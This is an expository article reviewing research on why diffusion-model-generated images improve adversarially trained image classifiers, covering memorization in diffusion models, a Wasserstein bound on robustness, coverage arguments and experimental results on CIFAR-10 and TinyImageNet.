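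Drawing an image means moving step by step from pure noise towards the denoiser's output while $\sigma$ falls. As Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, the closer the sample comes to one training image, the more weight that image gets and the harder the next step pulls the sample towards it, until the sample becomes a copy. With real images, one image comes to dominate early in the process. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a single image is almost certain to hold at least 95% of the weight once $\sigma$ has dropped to about 2.25, on a schedule that runs from 80 down to 0.002.

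The generators in this literature didn't reach that minimum. If they had, a million generated images would be the 50,000 originals about twenty times over. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained EDM on CIFAR-10 and checked 10,000 of its images for copies. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They found no copies at any point in training when they used all 50,000 training images, but more than 90% of the output was copies when they used only 1,000 and trained for ten times the usual number of epochs. The test compares pixels, so it could miss a copy that the model has shifted or mirrored.

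Memorization depends on more than the number of training images. When Gu and colleagues gave the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels and conditioned the model on them, more than 65% of the images it generated were copies of training images. Such a network can therefore memorize a large part of the dataset, and something in the usual training prevents it from doing so.

Even a diffusion model that memorizes doesn't match the exact minimizer. Dodson and colleagues trained EDM on 1,000 images, and 92.2% of its samples were copies. They added noise to test images and applied each denoiser once. For $\sigma$ below 0.3, the exact minimizer almost always returned something close to a single training image. The trained network almost never did so at very small noise levels, and its rate peaked at about 26% at intermediate ones. When they replaced the network between $\sigma = 0.14$ and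 $\sigma = 8.4$ with one trained on all 50,000 images, the share of copies fell from 92.2% to zero, but the same replacement at higher or lower noise levels changed almost nothing.

### How the network's architecture prevents copying

Everything new in a generated image therefore comes from the difference between the trained network and the exact minimizer. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested whether that difference is random. They trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then generated images from both models in each pair, starting from the same noise. With 100 photographs or fewer per model, each model reproduced its own training faces. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled photographs in either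 training set.

At that size, a model's output depends mostly on what the two training sets have in common and on the tendencies of the network, and hardly at all on which particular faces it has seen. The agreement doesn't prove that the models have learned the true distribution, because two networks of the same design could share the same mistake. The test also used twice as many images as CIFAR-10 has, and faces vary less than CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles.

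Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that their denoiser tends to break a noisy image into a sum of wave-like patterns, then keeps the strong ones and shrinks the weak ones. The patterns adapt to each image, running along its contours and across its smooth regions. They suit photographs, which consist largely of smooth regions with clean edges. On artificial images of this type, for which the best patterns are known, the network performed almost optimally. On other artificial images, for which wave patterns are a poor choice, the network still used some of them and did worse than it could have, much as a single Gaussian poorly fits a class with two clusters.

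The tendency may not extend to every diffusion model. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the wave-pattern account for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, but transformers don't appear to have this tendency.

Kamb and Ganguli derive a more specific account from two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. Equivariance means that the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. The denoiser with the smallest error among those with both properties is the weighted average above, with patches in place of whole images. Each pixel moves towards the central pixels of training patches that resemble its own surroundings, and these patches can come from any position in any training image.

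Distant parts of the picture can therefore follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches. Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The exact minimizer can produce only those two. With 3-by-3 patches, the local version can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of the 3-by-3 square around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image. A version with equivariance but not locality could produce only shifted copies of whole training images. The standard recipe already shifts its training images at random, so any benefit from locality and equivariance would probably have to come from new combinations of patches.

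The theory predicts individual images well. Kamb and Ganguli measured how the patch size shrinks in trained convolutional networks as an image forms, then gave their formula and the networks the same starting noise. On CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ between the predicted and actual images was at least 0.90. It fell to 0.77 for a CIFAR-10 network that also has attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image, compared with 0.48 for the exact minimizer. Attention often seemed to turn the mosaic into a recognizable object. DDPM has attention layers, so patch mosaics explain only part of what it produces.

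### How training time prevents copying

A network may also avoid copying because its training stops before copying begins. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale face images. They tracked image quality, measured by FID, and the share of generated images that were copies. Quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies appeared later, after about 300 steps per training image.

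With 1,000 images, that puts the first copies at about 300,000 steps. With 32,768 images, it would be almost 10 million, about a hundred times longer than the model needs to produce good images. The delay still grew in proportion to the size of the training set in a control experiment where every step used the entire set, so that each image had appeared equally often whatever the set's size. How often the network sees each image therefore doesn't fully explain the delay.

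Their explanation is that the exact minimizer has a smooth part, which is close to what the true distribution would give, and a jagged part, which depends on the individual training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. A larger training set makes the jagged part harder to learn, so it takes longer. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same two timescales for a simplified two-layer network on Gaussian data.

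The step counts don't transfer directly to the CIFAR-10 generators. The face experiments used networks with 1 to 16 million weights and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models use the Adam optimizer. On synthetic data, training with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps.

In Bonnaire and colleagues' account, both architecture and training time can affect whether a model copies its training data. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent the exact minimizer, and no amount of training leads to copying. For smaller sets, copying depends on when training stops. Other explanations are in dispute. Dodson and colleagues cite one group that attributes generalization to the randomness of the training targets, and another that found models still generalize at noise levels where the target is practically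 unique.

For adversarial training, why a generator misses the minimum matters less than what it produces instead. One that produces smooth, plausible recombinations of its training images supplies a useful assumption about photographs. Missing the minimum isn't enough by itself, since the baseline with one Gaussian per class also misses it and produces colored blurs.

### A generator with new information, on TinyImageNet

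A generator can add information without violating the inequality if it has learned from other photographs. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of generator on TinyImageNet. They trained one EDM on TinyImageNet alone and took the other, already trained on all of ImageNet, from EDM's developers. They drew a million images from each to train a WRN-28-10.

| Training data for the generator | Real share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
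|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 1 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| TinyImageNet only | 0.4 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| All of ImageNet | 0.2 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator trained without outside photographs added 1.84 points of robust accuracy, and the one trained with them added 9.74. New information would account for about four fifths of the larger gain if the two runs differed only in those photographs, but they also differ in the share of real images and in the origin of the generators. The ImageNet model came already trained from its developers, and the TinyImageNet model may have been worse for its purpose. The baseline comes from Gowal and colleagues' earlier paper, although the network, batch size and number of epochs are the same in all three rows.

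Generator quality matters even with the outside photographs. The older ImageNet diffusion model that Gowal and colleagues used gave 26.66%, 4.64 points below the result with the ImageNet EDM, even though the older model's run had twice the batch size and twice as many epochs.

The 1.84-point gain on TinyImageNet is unusually small for a generator trained without outside data. On CIFAR-100, which has about as many images per class, a million EDM images raised robust accuracy by 8.66 points, though with a larger classifier. A shortage of images per class therefore can't fully explain the weak result on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet's images are larger and more varied, which probably makes them harder to model.

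### Using the generator's internal features

If a diffusion model helps because it has organized the training data in a useful way, there may be other ways to pass on that organization besides its images. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the internal features of an EDM, the values its middle layers compute while it removes noise. On CIFAR-10, they used the same EDM that had produced the generated images and kept its weights fixed.

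During adversarial training, the classifier receives an attacked image. The EDM receives the original image with a little random noise and the correct class label. A small additional network converts the classifier's features into the same format as the EDM's, and an extra loss term rewards similarity between the two sets of features. After training, the EDM and the additional network are no longer needed, so classifying an image takes the same amount of computation as before.

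The inequality applies here just as it does to generated images, because the EDM's features depend on the same 50,000 training images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose in every setting:

| Network | Generated images | Without EDM features | With EDM features | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
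| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |

The gains with generated images are small, but they are several times the variation between runs that Huang and colleagues report. Some of the baselines come from other papers, so minor differences in setup could account for part of the gains. The largest gain came without any generated images, which suggests that the features and the images partly provide the same benefit. However, that result also comes from a different network, and the features still helped even with 50 million images.

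As a control, Huang and colleagues tested whether features from any network trained on noisy images would also help. They trained the encoder half of the EDM's architecture to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. With these features as the target, the WRN-28-10 with a million generated images reached only 62.62%, lower than with no target. The benefit seems to depend on learning to generate images, not just on exposure to noise.

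The two uses of the EDM also had opposite effects on how many independent directions (principal components) the classifier uses in its features. Huang and colleagues counted how many they had to keep to preserve 99% of the classifier's clean accuracy. A WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training needed 14. Adding generated images reduced the number to 11, while aligning the classifier's features with the EDM's raised it to 42. Doing both gave 15.

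## First explanation: generated images approximate the true distribution better than the training set

Adversarial training aims for a low worst-case loss on the true distribution of images, but it can average that loss over only 50,000 photographs. The most direct explanation for the gain is that a diffusion model's images approximate the true distribution better than those photographs do. The generated images add no new evidence about the world, but they use the evidence in the photographs to fill in plausible images around and between them.

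### Why random noise would not do the same job

As a distribution, the training set puts a probability of 1/50,000 on each photograph and zero on everything else. Adversarial training extends each photograph to a small box, since the attacker may change every color value by up to 8 steps. If color values run from 0 to 1, the corners of this box are a Euclidean distance of 1.74 from the photograph. Images are usually much farther apart. Sehwag and colleagues report an average pixel distance of 9.34 between a DDPM image and the nearest real one. They don't state the norm, but if the distance is Euclidean on the same scale, it corresponds to a typical difference of about 43 steps per color value.

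The simplest way to spread the points out would be to add random noise to each photograph. If the noise changes each value by at most 8 steps, the noisy image stays inside the box that the attack already searches for the worst image. Centering a new attack on the noisy image extends the search to at most 16 steps from the original photograph, so the result is roughly adversarial training with a larger threat model.

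Stronger noise moves a picture outside the box, but mostly in directions that don't lead to similar photographs. Photographs similar to a picture of a frog differ from it in a limited number of ways, such as pose, lighting and background. If these amount to 30 independent directions out of 3,072, only about 1% of the noise's squared length falls along them, because random noise spreads evenly over all directions. Moving the picture 5 units along those 30 directions would therefore take noise with a total length of about 50, or a standard deviation of 0.9 per color value, which is far more than it takes to make the frog unrecognizable.

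Useful smoothing therefore has to follow the directions in which real images vary. A diffusion model can do this because its denoiser keeps patterns that are common in photographs and removes the rest.

According to Gowal and colleagues, data augmentation methods beyond random flips and crops had failed to improve adversarial training, and they suspect that the altered images stay too close to the originals. To test this, they took 10,000 images made with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and 10,000 DDPM images, and found each image's nearest neighbor in the feature space of the Inception network. The neighbor could be a training image, a test image or another image made by the same method.

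| Source | Neighbor is a training image | Neighbor is a test image | Neighbor is from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% |
| Ideal generator | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The nearest neighbor of a DDPM image is about as likely to be a test photograph, which the model never saw, as a training photograph. This is good evidence that the model smooths the training set and doesn't just make variations on it. The images don't match the true distribution perfectly, because they resemble one another more than they should. Gowal and colleagues caution that distance in this feature space is an inaccurate measure.

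In the face experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, diffusion models trained on separate sets of photographs produced nearly identical images. This further supports the explanation, because the generators depended much less on which photographs happened to be sampled than the training sets did.

### Splitting robustness into three terms

Sehwag and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality. They define the robustness of a classifier $h$ as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that $h$ gets wrong:

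$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance such as the Euclidean one. An image that $h$ gets wrong without an attack counts as 0.

Suppose we train $h$ only on a sample $\hat S$ from the generator's distribution $\hat{\mathcal D}$. Its robustness on real images equals its robustness on $\hat S$ plus two differences: the change from $\hat S$ to $\hat{\mathcal D}$, and the change from $\hat{\mathcal D}$ to $\mathcal D$. If we assume that both changes are for the worse and average over possible samples, we get a lower bound:

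$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal D)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat S)\;-\;\underbrace{\big|\mathbb E[\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat S)]\big|}_{\text{generalization penalty}}\;-\;\underbrace{\big|\mathbb E[\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal D})]\big|}_{\text{shift penalty}}$$

The generalization penalty is the difference in robust accuracy between the generated images used in training and new ones from the same generator, and it shrinks as the training sample grows. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million images from StyleGAN, a generator trained to make images that a second network misclassifies as real. Robust accuracy kept rising with the number of images, both on new StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set, although they measured it with a weak four-step attack to save computation.

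The shift penalty comes from the generator's mistakes, and drawing more images doesn't reduce it. Training on real photographs has no shift penalty, but having only 50,000 images limits how far its generalization penalty can fall. Replacing photographs with generated images helps if it lowers the generalization penalty by more than the shift penalty it adds.

### A bound on the shift penalty

To bound the shift penalty, Sehwag and colleagues use the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class $y$, consider every way of pairing the real images with the generated images of that class, and choose the pairing $J$ with the smallest average distance. The conditional Wasserstein distance is the average of these values over the classes:

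$$W(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})=\mathbb E_{y}\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb E_{(x,\hat x)\sim J}\,d(x,\hat x)\Big]$$

Their Theorem 1 states that if the classes are equally common in both distributions, then for every classifier $h$:

$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal D})-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal D)\big|\;\le\; W(\mathcal D,\hat{\mathcal D})$$

The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. Let $x$ be a real image and $\hat x$ its generated partner. One way to get from $x$ to a point that $h$ gets wrong is to go to $\hat x$ first, then to the nearest such point from there. Both images have the same label, so this point is also an error for $x$:

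$$\inf_{x'} d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+\inf_{x'} d(\hat x,x')$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mathrm{Rob}(h,\mathcal D)\le W+\mathrm{Rob}(h,\hat{\mathcal D})$. Swapping the roles of real and generated images gives the other half of the theorem. For example, if a generated frog is 1.0 from the nearest error and 0.3 from its real partner, the real frog is at least 0.7 from any error.

No better bound holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. If the generated distribution is made by moving each real image the same fraction of the way to a classifier's nearest error, that classifier's average robustness falls by exactly the average distance moved. Sehwag and colleagues point out that a particular training method might still do much better than the bound, but they leave that question open.

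They also prove that mixing in a share $p$ of real data multiplies the bound by $1-p$, so a real share of 0.3 would reduce it by 30%. The proof assumes the real data are new draws from the true distribution, but the standard recipe reuses the same 50,000 photographs.

### The bound is probably too loose for CIFAR-10

The theorem is informative only if $W$ is small compared with the distances that matter for robustness. In Sehwag and colleagues' Euclidean threat model, an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 127/255, or about 0.5. For $W$ to be that small, a typical real image and its generated partner could differ by only about 2.3 steps per color value on the 0–255 scale.

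Current generators probably don't come that close. Suppose 95% of the real images had perfect generated partners, but the other 5% had to pair with images about 10 units away. That 5% alone would bring $W$ to 0.5. Wrong labels also increase $W$, because each pair must belong to the same class. Sehwag and colleagues compared pseudo-labels from three accurate classifiers, which disagreed on up to 10% of the DDPM images.

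Guaranteeing robust accuracy requires an even smaller distance. Write $R_\varepsilon$ for robust accuracy against perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$. The same pairing argument shows that for any $t>0$:

$$R_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal D)\;\ge\;R_{\varepsilon+t}(\hat{\mathcal D})-\frac{W}{t}$$

The two images are more than $t$ apart in at most a fraction $W/t$ of the pairs. In every other pair, if the classifier resists perturbations up to $\varepsilon+t$ on the generated image, it resists them up to $\varepsilon$ on the real one. With $\varepsilon$ and $t$ both at 0.5, $W/t$ is below 10% only if $W$ is below 0.05, about a quarter of a step per color value. Even then, the classifier would have to resist perturbations twice as long as usual on generated images.

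$W$ is hard to measure directly. Even a perfect generator's images would probably be about 9 units from the nearest of the 50,000 photographs, so the distance between two finite sets of images would be large however good the generator was. Sehwag and colleagues instead use ARC, which measures how well real and generated images can still be told apart under attack. But they prove only that $W$ is at least four times ARC, so $W$ could be large even when ARC is low.

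They tested the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each a Gaussian distribution in 128 dimensions. They shifted the means and covariances and measured how much a trained network's robustness changed. The change stayed below the bound, as the theorem guarantees.

The explanation could still be right even though the bound is loose. The training set is also far from the true distribution, probably about 9 units or more by the same reasoning, so a generator could be much closer and still be too far away for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. The theorem also covers classifiers that fail exactly where the generator is wrong, and trained networks may lose much less robustness than those.

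Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of a closer match in a setting where they knew the true distribution, by treating images from another generator, BigGAN, as the real data. They trained classifiers on mixtures of BigGAN images and blurry Gaussian samples, and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, robust accuracy improved, and error under attack fell close to zero for every network size they tried. BigGAN's images are less varied than photographs, though, so this result probably overstates what perfect samples would achieve on CIFAR-10.

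### A linear model in which the error can be calculated

A tighter analysis has to account for the training method. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) do this for linear and logistic regression under attacks of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$. They analyze the standard recipe, with $n_1$ real examples and $n_2$ generated inputs labeled by a model fitted without attacks (the clean model). They calculate the excess adversarial risk, which is the trained model's worst-case loss minus the lowest possible worst-case loss.

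When $n_1$ is large, this excess consists mainly of a label term, a generator term and a term for their interaction. The label term comes from the clean model's errors in labeling the generated inputs. The generator term comes from differences between the generator's distribution and the true one. At the best robust weights, the average gradient of the loss is zero over the true distribution but usually not over the generator's. This nonzero gradient moves the trained weights away from the best ones, no matter how many inputs the generator supplies. With a perfect generator and unlimited samples, only the label term remains.

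Whether this is an improvement depends on the strength of the attack. If there is no attack, training on unlimited generated data recovers the clean model that supplied the labels, including its errors, so nothing improves. Under attack, the worst-case squared loss of a linear model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(\theta^\top(x+\delta)-y\big)^2=\big(|\theta^\top x-y|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

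The clean model's errors affect only the label $y$, and the term $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ doesn't depend on the label. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the error from wrong labels becomes small compared with the error of adversarial training on the real examples alone.

The distribution of the inputs also matters more under attack. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, the best clean weights $\theta_0$ don't depend on $\Sigma$, but the best robust weights do:

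$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0, \qquad \lambda_\varepsilon>0$$

Along a principal direction in which the inputs have variance $s$, this multiplies the weight by $s/(s+\lambda_\varepsilon)$. If $\lambda_\varepsilon=1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps about 9%. A small perturbation can easily swamp the second direction, so a robust model has to rely on the first. To do that, it must learn from the data which directions vary most. Xing and colleagues prove that every method has some extra error when $\Sigma$ is unknown, and that this error grows with $\varepsilon^2$.

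New unlabeled inputs would improve the estimate of $\Sigma$, but a generator fitted to the same $n_1$ examples can't supply any. Xing and colleagues study this case with an example where correlations between coordinates fade with distance, much as they do between the pixels of a photograph. A generator that assumes this pattern can estimate $\Sigma$ more accurately, and in high dimensions the error from the generator becomes negligible compared with the error from the labels. Plain adversarial training has no simple way to use the same assumption. The gain therefore comes from the assumption built into the generator, as in the example with eight points.

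Even a poor generator can help a little in this model. A small number of its samples reduces the variance of the trained weights, but a large number shifts them towards the wrong solution. Giving the generated samples less weight limits this error, and with the best weight, adding more samples always helps. Gowal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a deep network trained with blurry Gaussian images. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points at a real share of 0.8 but did not improve at real shares below 0.5.

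### What carries over to deep networks

The theory doesn't cover deep networks, and its main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the real training data, which is false in the standard recipe. Only the example with fading correlations drops this assumption. The theory also assumes that each pseudo-label is drawn at random from the clean model's predicted probabilities, whereas the recipe uses the most likely class.

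Two of this explanation's predictions still fit the results on CIFAR-10. One is that wrong labels do limited damage. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their labeling classifier, which had 95.68% clean accuracy, with one that had only 74.47%, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, still well above the 54.44% it reached without generated images.

Generated images also help adversarial training more than ordinary training. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without adversarial attacks on a million DDPM images and no real ones, and it reached 94.8% clean accuracy. This network usually achieves about the same with the 50,000 real images, so the larger set brought little or no benefit. With adversarial training, the same million images gave better results than the real ones.

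Xing and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support the theory less directly, because they used real photographs in place of generated images. They trained networks to tell airplanes from cars using 1,000 labeled photographs and additional images that had only pseudo-labels. Half of the additional images showed neither airplanes nor cars, to imitate a poor generator. Accuracy under attack was 78.47% with 200 additional images and 86.22% with 18,000. Choosing the weight of the additional images during training raised accuracy with 18,000 images to 87.65%. The experiment shows that the method tolerates bad samples, but not that a generator trained on the same 1,000 photographs would help, because the additional photographs of airplanes and cars contained new information.

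### Training on generated images alone

If generated images approximate the true distribution better than the training set does, a classifier should be able to learn from them without the original photographs. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million DDPM images alone, and it reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 real images. Gowal and colleagues also found that a WRN-28-10 was more robust when trained only on generated images than when trained only on real ones.

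The size of the difference depends on the baseline. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained without generated images, reached 50.64%. Their training procedure was somewhat different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the advantage of the generated images may be closer to 2.5 points than to 4.4.

The quality of the generator's distribution matters, not just the number of images. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the experiment with six other generators, drawing a million images from each. Robust accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 45.0%, lower in every case than with the 50,000 photographs.

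But the DDPM training set is 20 times larger than the set of photographs, so the result doesn't show that one generated image improves robustness as much as one photograph. In the decomposition, using a million images reduces the generalization penalty by more than the shift penalty adds. Training on 50,000 DDPM images would remove the difference in size, and training on a million new photographs would show how much the shift reduces robustness. A larger set also makes it harder for the network to memorize individual images, which could help even if the generator's distribution were no closer to the true one than the training set is.

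Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier only on generated images and showed it each image once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. Because no image was repeated, the generalization penalty was probably close to zero. The remaining errors on real images would then come from the shift between generated and real images, the limits of the network and its training, and test images that are hard to classify under any attack.

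Real images remain useful alongside generated ones. Sehwag and colleagues tried ten weights, from 0 to 1, for the real images in a ResNet-18's training loss, and 0.4 gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. If the generator matched the true distribution, 50,000 real images would add almost nothing to a much larger generated set. The generator therefore probably loses something that the real images contain.

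## Second explanation: generated images fill gaps and class boundaries

The second explanation depends less on the generated images being realistic. Adversarial training only constrains a classifier near its training images, and 50,000 photographs leave most of the space of possible images empty. Labeled images in those gaps constrain the classifier there too, and they might help even if they don't look like real photographs.

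### Blurry images that still help

The best evidence for this view comes from the Gaussian images that Gowal and colleagues mixed into the training set. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 5,000 training images, reduced each image to 200 coordinates with principal component analysis, and fitted a single Gaussian to the result. They drew 100,000 samples per class and converted them back into pixels. The samples are extremely blurry but varied.

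Training WRN-28-10 classifiers on mixtures of these samples and real photographs improved robust accuracy at every proportion of real photographs between 50% and 90%. Robust accuracy peaked at 55.37% with 80% real photographs, 0.93 points above the average of ten runs without generated images. The benefit disappeared when real photographs made up less than half of the mixture.

Chance could explain much of those 0.93 points. The ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.39, so the gain is about 2.4 standard deviations. But the 80% mixture was the best of several, and picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the effect. If the blurry samples did nothing, the best of ten mixtures would still beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.6 points.

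The effect is still probably real, because neighboring mixtures also beat the baseline average. If five mixtures from 50% to 90% were tested, all five would beat it by luck only about once in 32 times. The noise may also be smaller than 0.39, since two runs with the same settings differed by only 0.12 points on average.

Even at face value, 0.93 points is about 15% of the 6.29 points that the same network gained from DDPM images. Varied but unrealistic images can therefore explain only a small part of the total gain.

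### When coverage is enough

Gowal and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why poor images can help. Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of realistic images, $f^\star$ the true labeling, $f_{\mathrm{NR}}$ the ordinary classifier that supplies pseudo-labels, and $S$ the set of allowed perturbations. $P(W)$ and $\hat P(W)$ are the probabilities that a true image and a generated image fall in a set $W$. The argument uses four conditions:

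- **Accurate pseudo-labels:** $f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)=f^\star(x)$ for every $x\in\mathcal X$.
- **Matching distribution:** $\hat P(W)=P(W)$ for every measurable set $W\subseteq\mathcal X$.
- **No generated adversarial examples:** $\hat P\big(\{x+\delta : x\in\mathcal X,\ \delta\in S,\ f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x+\delta)\ne f_{\mathrm{NR}}(x)\}\big)=0$.
- **Coverage:** $\hat P(W)>0$ for every open set $W\subseteq\mathcal X$.

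A network with limited capacity does as well training on generated images as on the true distribution if the images' pseudo-labels are accurate and their distribution matches the true one, because the two training objectives are then identical.

A network with unlimited capacity can learn to be robust from generated images if their pseudo-labels are accurate, they cover the realistic images, and none of them are adversarial examples, even if their distribution doesn't match the real one. Such a network can assign each generated image's label to the whole box of perturbations around it, which brings its error under attack on generated images to zero. Suppose the network still failed on some set of realistic images. Because the generator covers every part of $\mathcal X$, it would sometimes draw images from that set, and their labels would be right. The network would then fail on generated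 images too, which contradicts the zero error.

The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the published one. Two boxes that reach 8 steps in each direction can overlap when their centers are up to 16 steps apart, but the condition on adversarial examples rules out conflicting labels only within 8 steps of a realistic image. The conclusion holds if no generated image within 16 steps of a realistic one has a different label.

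Capacity matters because an unlimited network can fit every blurry image and every photograph, however often the generator produces each kind. A limited network can't fit them all equally well, so if most of its training images are blurry, it will fit those better than the photographs. This is consistent with the drop in robust accuracy when fewer than 50% of the training images are real.

The theory fits the Gaussian experiment less well than it seems to. The blurry samples don't strictly satisfy the coverage condition, because they lie on ten 200-dimensional slices, one per class, of a 3,072-dimensional space. A photograph off these slices has a neighborhood in which the generator never produces an image. The condition also requires only a probability above zero, which can be too small to produce any useful images in a million draws.

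The condition on adversarial examples is easier to accept. Gowal and colleagues point out that random sampling is unlikely to produce an adversarial example, since even strong gradient-free attacks need thousands of queries to find one.

### Testing coverage and label accuracy

To separate coverage from realism, Gowal and colleagues again used BigGAN images as the true distribution. They kept 99% of the training samples as Gaussian blurs and took the other 1% from BigGAN, increasing the number of BigGAN classes from zero to ten. This increased coverage while the overall match to the true distribution stayed poor. Larger networks benefited more from the extra classes. With all ten, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy on new BigGAN images was 17.37 points higher than the ResNet-18's. The difference between networks was much smaller when BigGAN images made up most of the training set.

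These results agree with the theory that capacity can compensate for a poor generator, but the test is coarse because it varies coverage by adding whole classes. A classifier can hardly learn what a class looks like from blurry images alone. On CIFAR-10, the gaps that a diffusion model might fill are within and between classes that the classifier has already learned.

Even at 1%, a run of the usual length would include almost 200,000 BigGAN examples, counting repeats, because it has about 19,000 batches of 1,024 images. BigGAN images are also unusually easy to classify. A WRN-28-10 trained only on BigGAN images was 51.61 points more robust on new BigGAN images than on the CIFAR-10 test set.

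Both versions of the theory require accurate pseudo-labels, but in practice many can be wrong without much loss of robust accuracy. As described above, labeling the images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by just 2.58 points, to 58.15%. The WRN-70-16's fell more, by 3.75 points to 59.83%, possibly because it has more capacity to fit the bad labels.

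Generating images by class, which removes the need for a classifier to label them, helps a little. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% robust accuracy with a million images from a class-conditional EDM and 62.45% with a million from an unconditional one. The class-conditional images also had a slightly better FID, so label accuracy may explain only part of the 0.9-point difference.

### Where generated images lie

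If generated images fill gaps, they should lie close to photographs the classifier hasn't seen. Gowal and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbor test using Inception features and found that DDPM images were about as close to test photographs as to training ones. They also tested images from other generators.

They also measured coverage by finding the closest test photograph to each generated image, then counting the different test photographs found. Even real training photographs cover only 52.27% of the test set, because several images often have the same closest test photograph.

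The table also lists, for each generator, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million of its images. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into images, and StyleGAN2 is an improved version of StyleGAN.

| Source | Nearest is a training photo | Nearest is a test photo | Nearest is from the same source | Test photos covered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
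| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 45.61% | – |
| Gaussian per class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

Classifiers tend to be more robust when they are trained on images from generators that cover more of the test set. DDPM images cover 49.10% of the test photographs, almost as many as real training photographs do. BigGAN images look far better than Gaussian blurs but raised robust accuracy by only 0.62 points more, which suggests that realism isn't enough.

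But coverage alone can't explain the results. Mixup covers 45.61% of the test photographs, more than BigGAN does, yet it doesn't improve adversarial training. Its images are spread widely because the training photographs are, but they stay close to those photographs. Useful images apparently have to be widely spread and also different from the training set. Gowal and colleagues call such images complementary.

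Other common augmentations have the same weakness as mixup. The nearest neighbor of an augmented image was a test photograph only 3.47% of the time for Cutout, which blanks out part of a picture, and 7.40% of the time for CutMix, which pastes in a piece of another picture.

StyleGAN2 and DDPM also have almost the same coverage, but robust accuracy was 2.56 points higher with DDPM images, so measured coverage explains little of this difference.

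The measurements also depend on the feature space. With features from another network, VGG, the nearest neighbor of a DDPM image was a training photograph 31.20% of the time and a test photograph 26.39% of the time. This suggests that DDPM images resemble training photographs slightly more than test photographs, a difference that doesn't appear with the Inception features.

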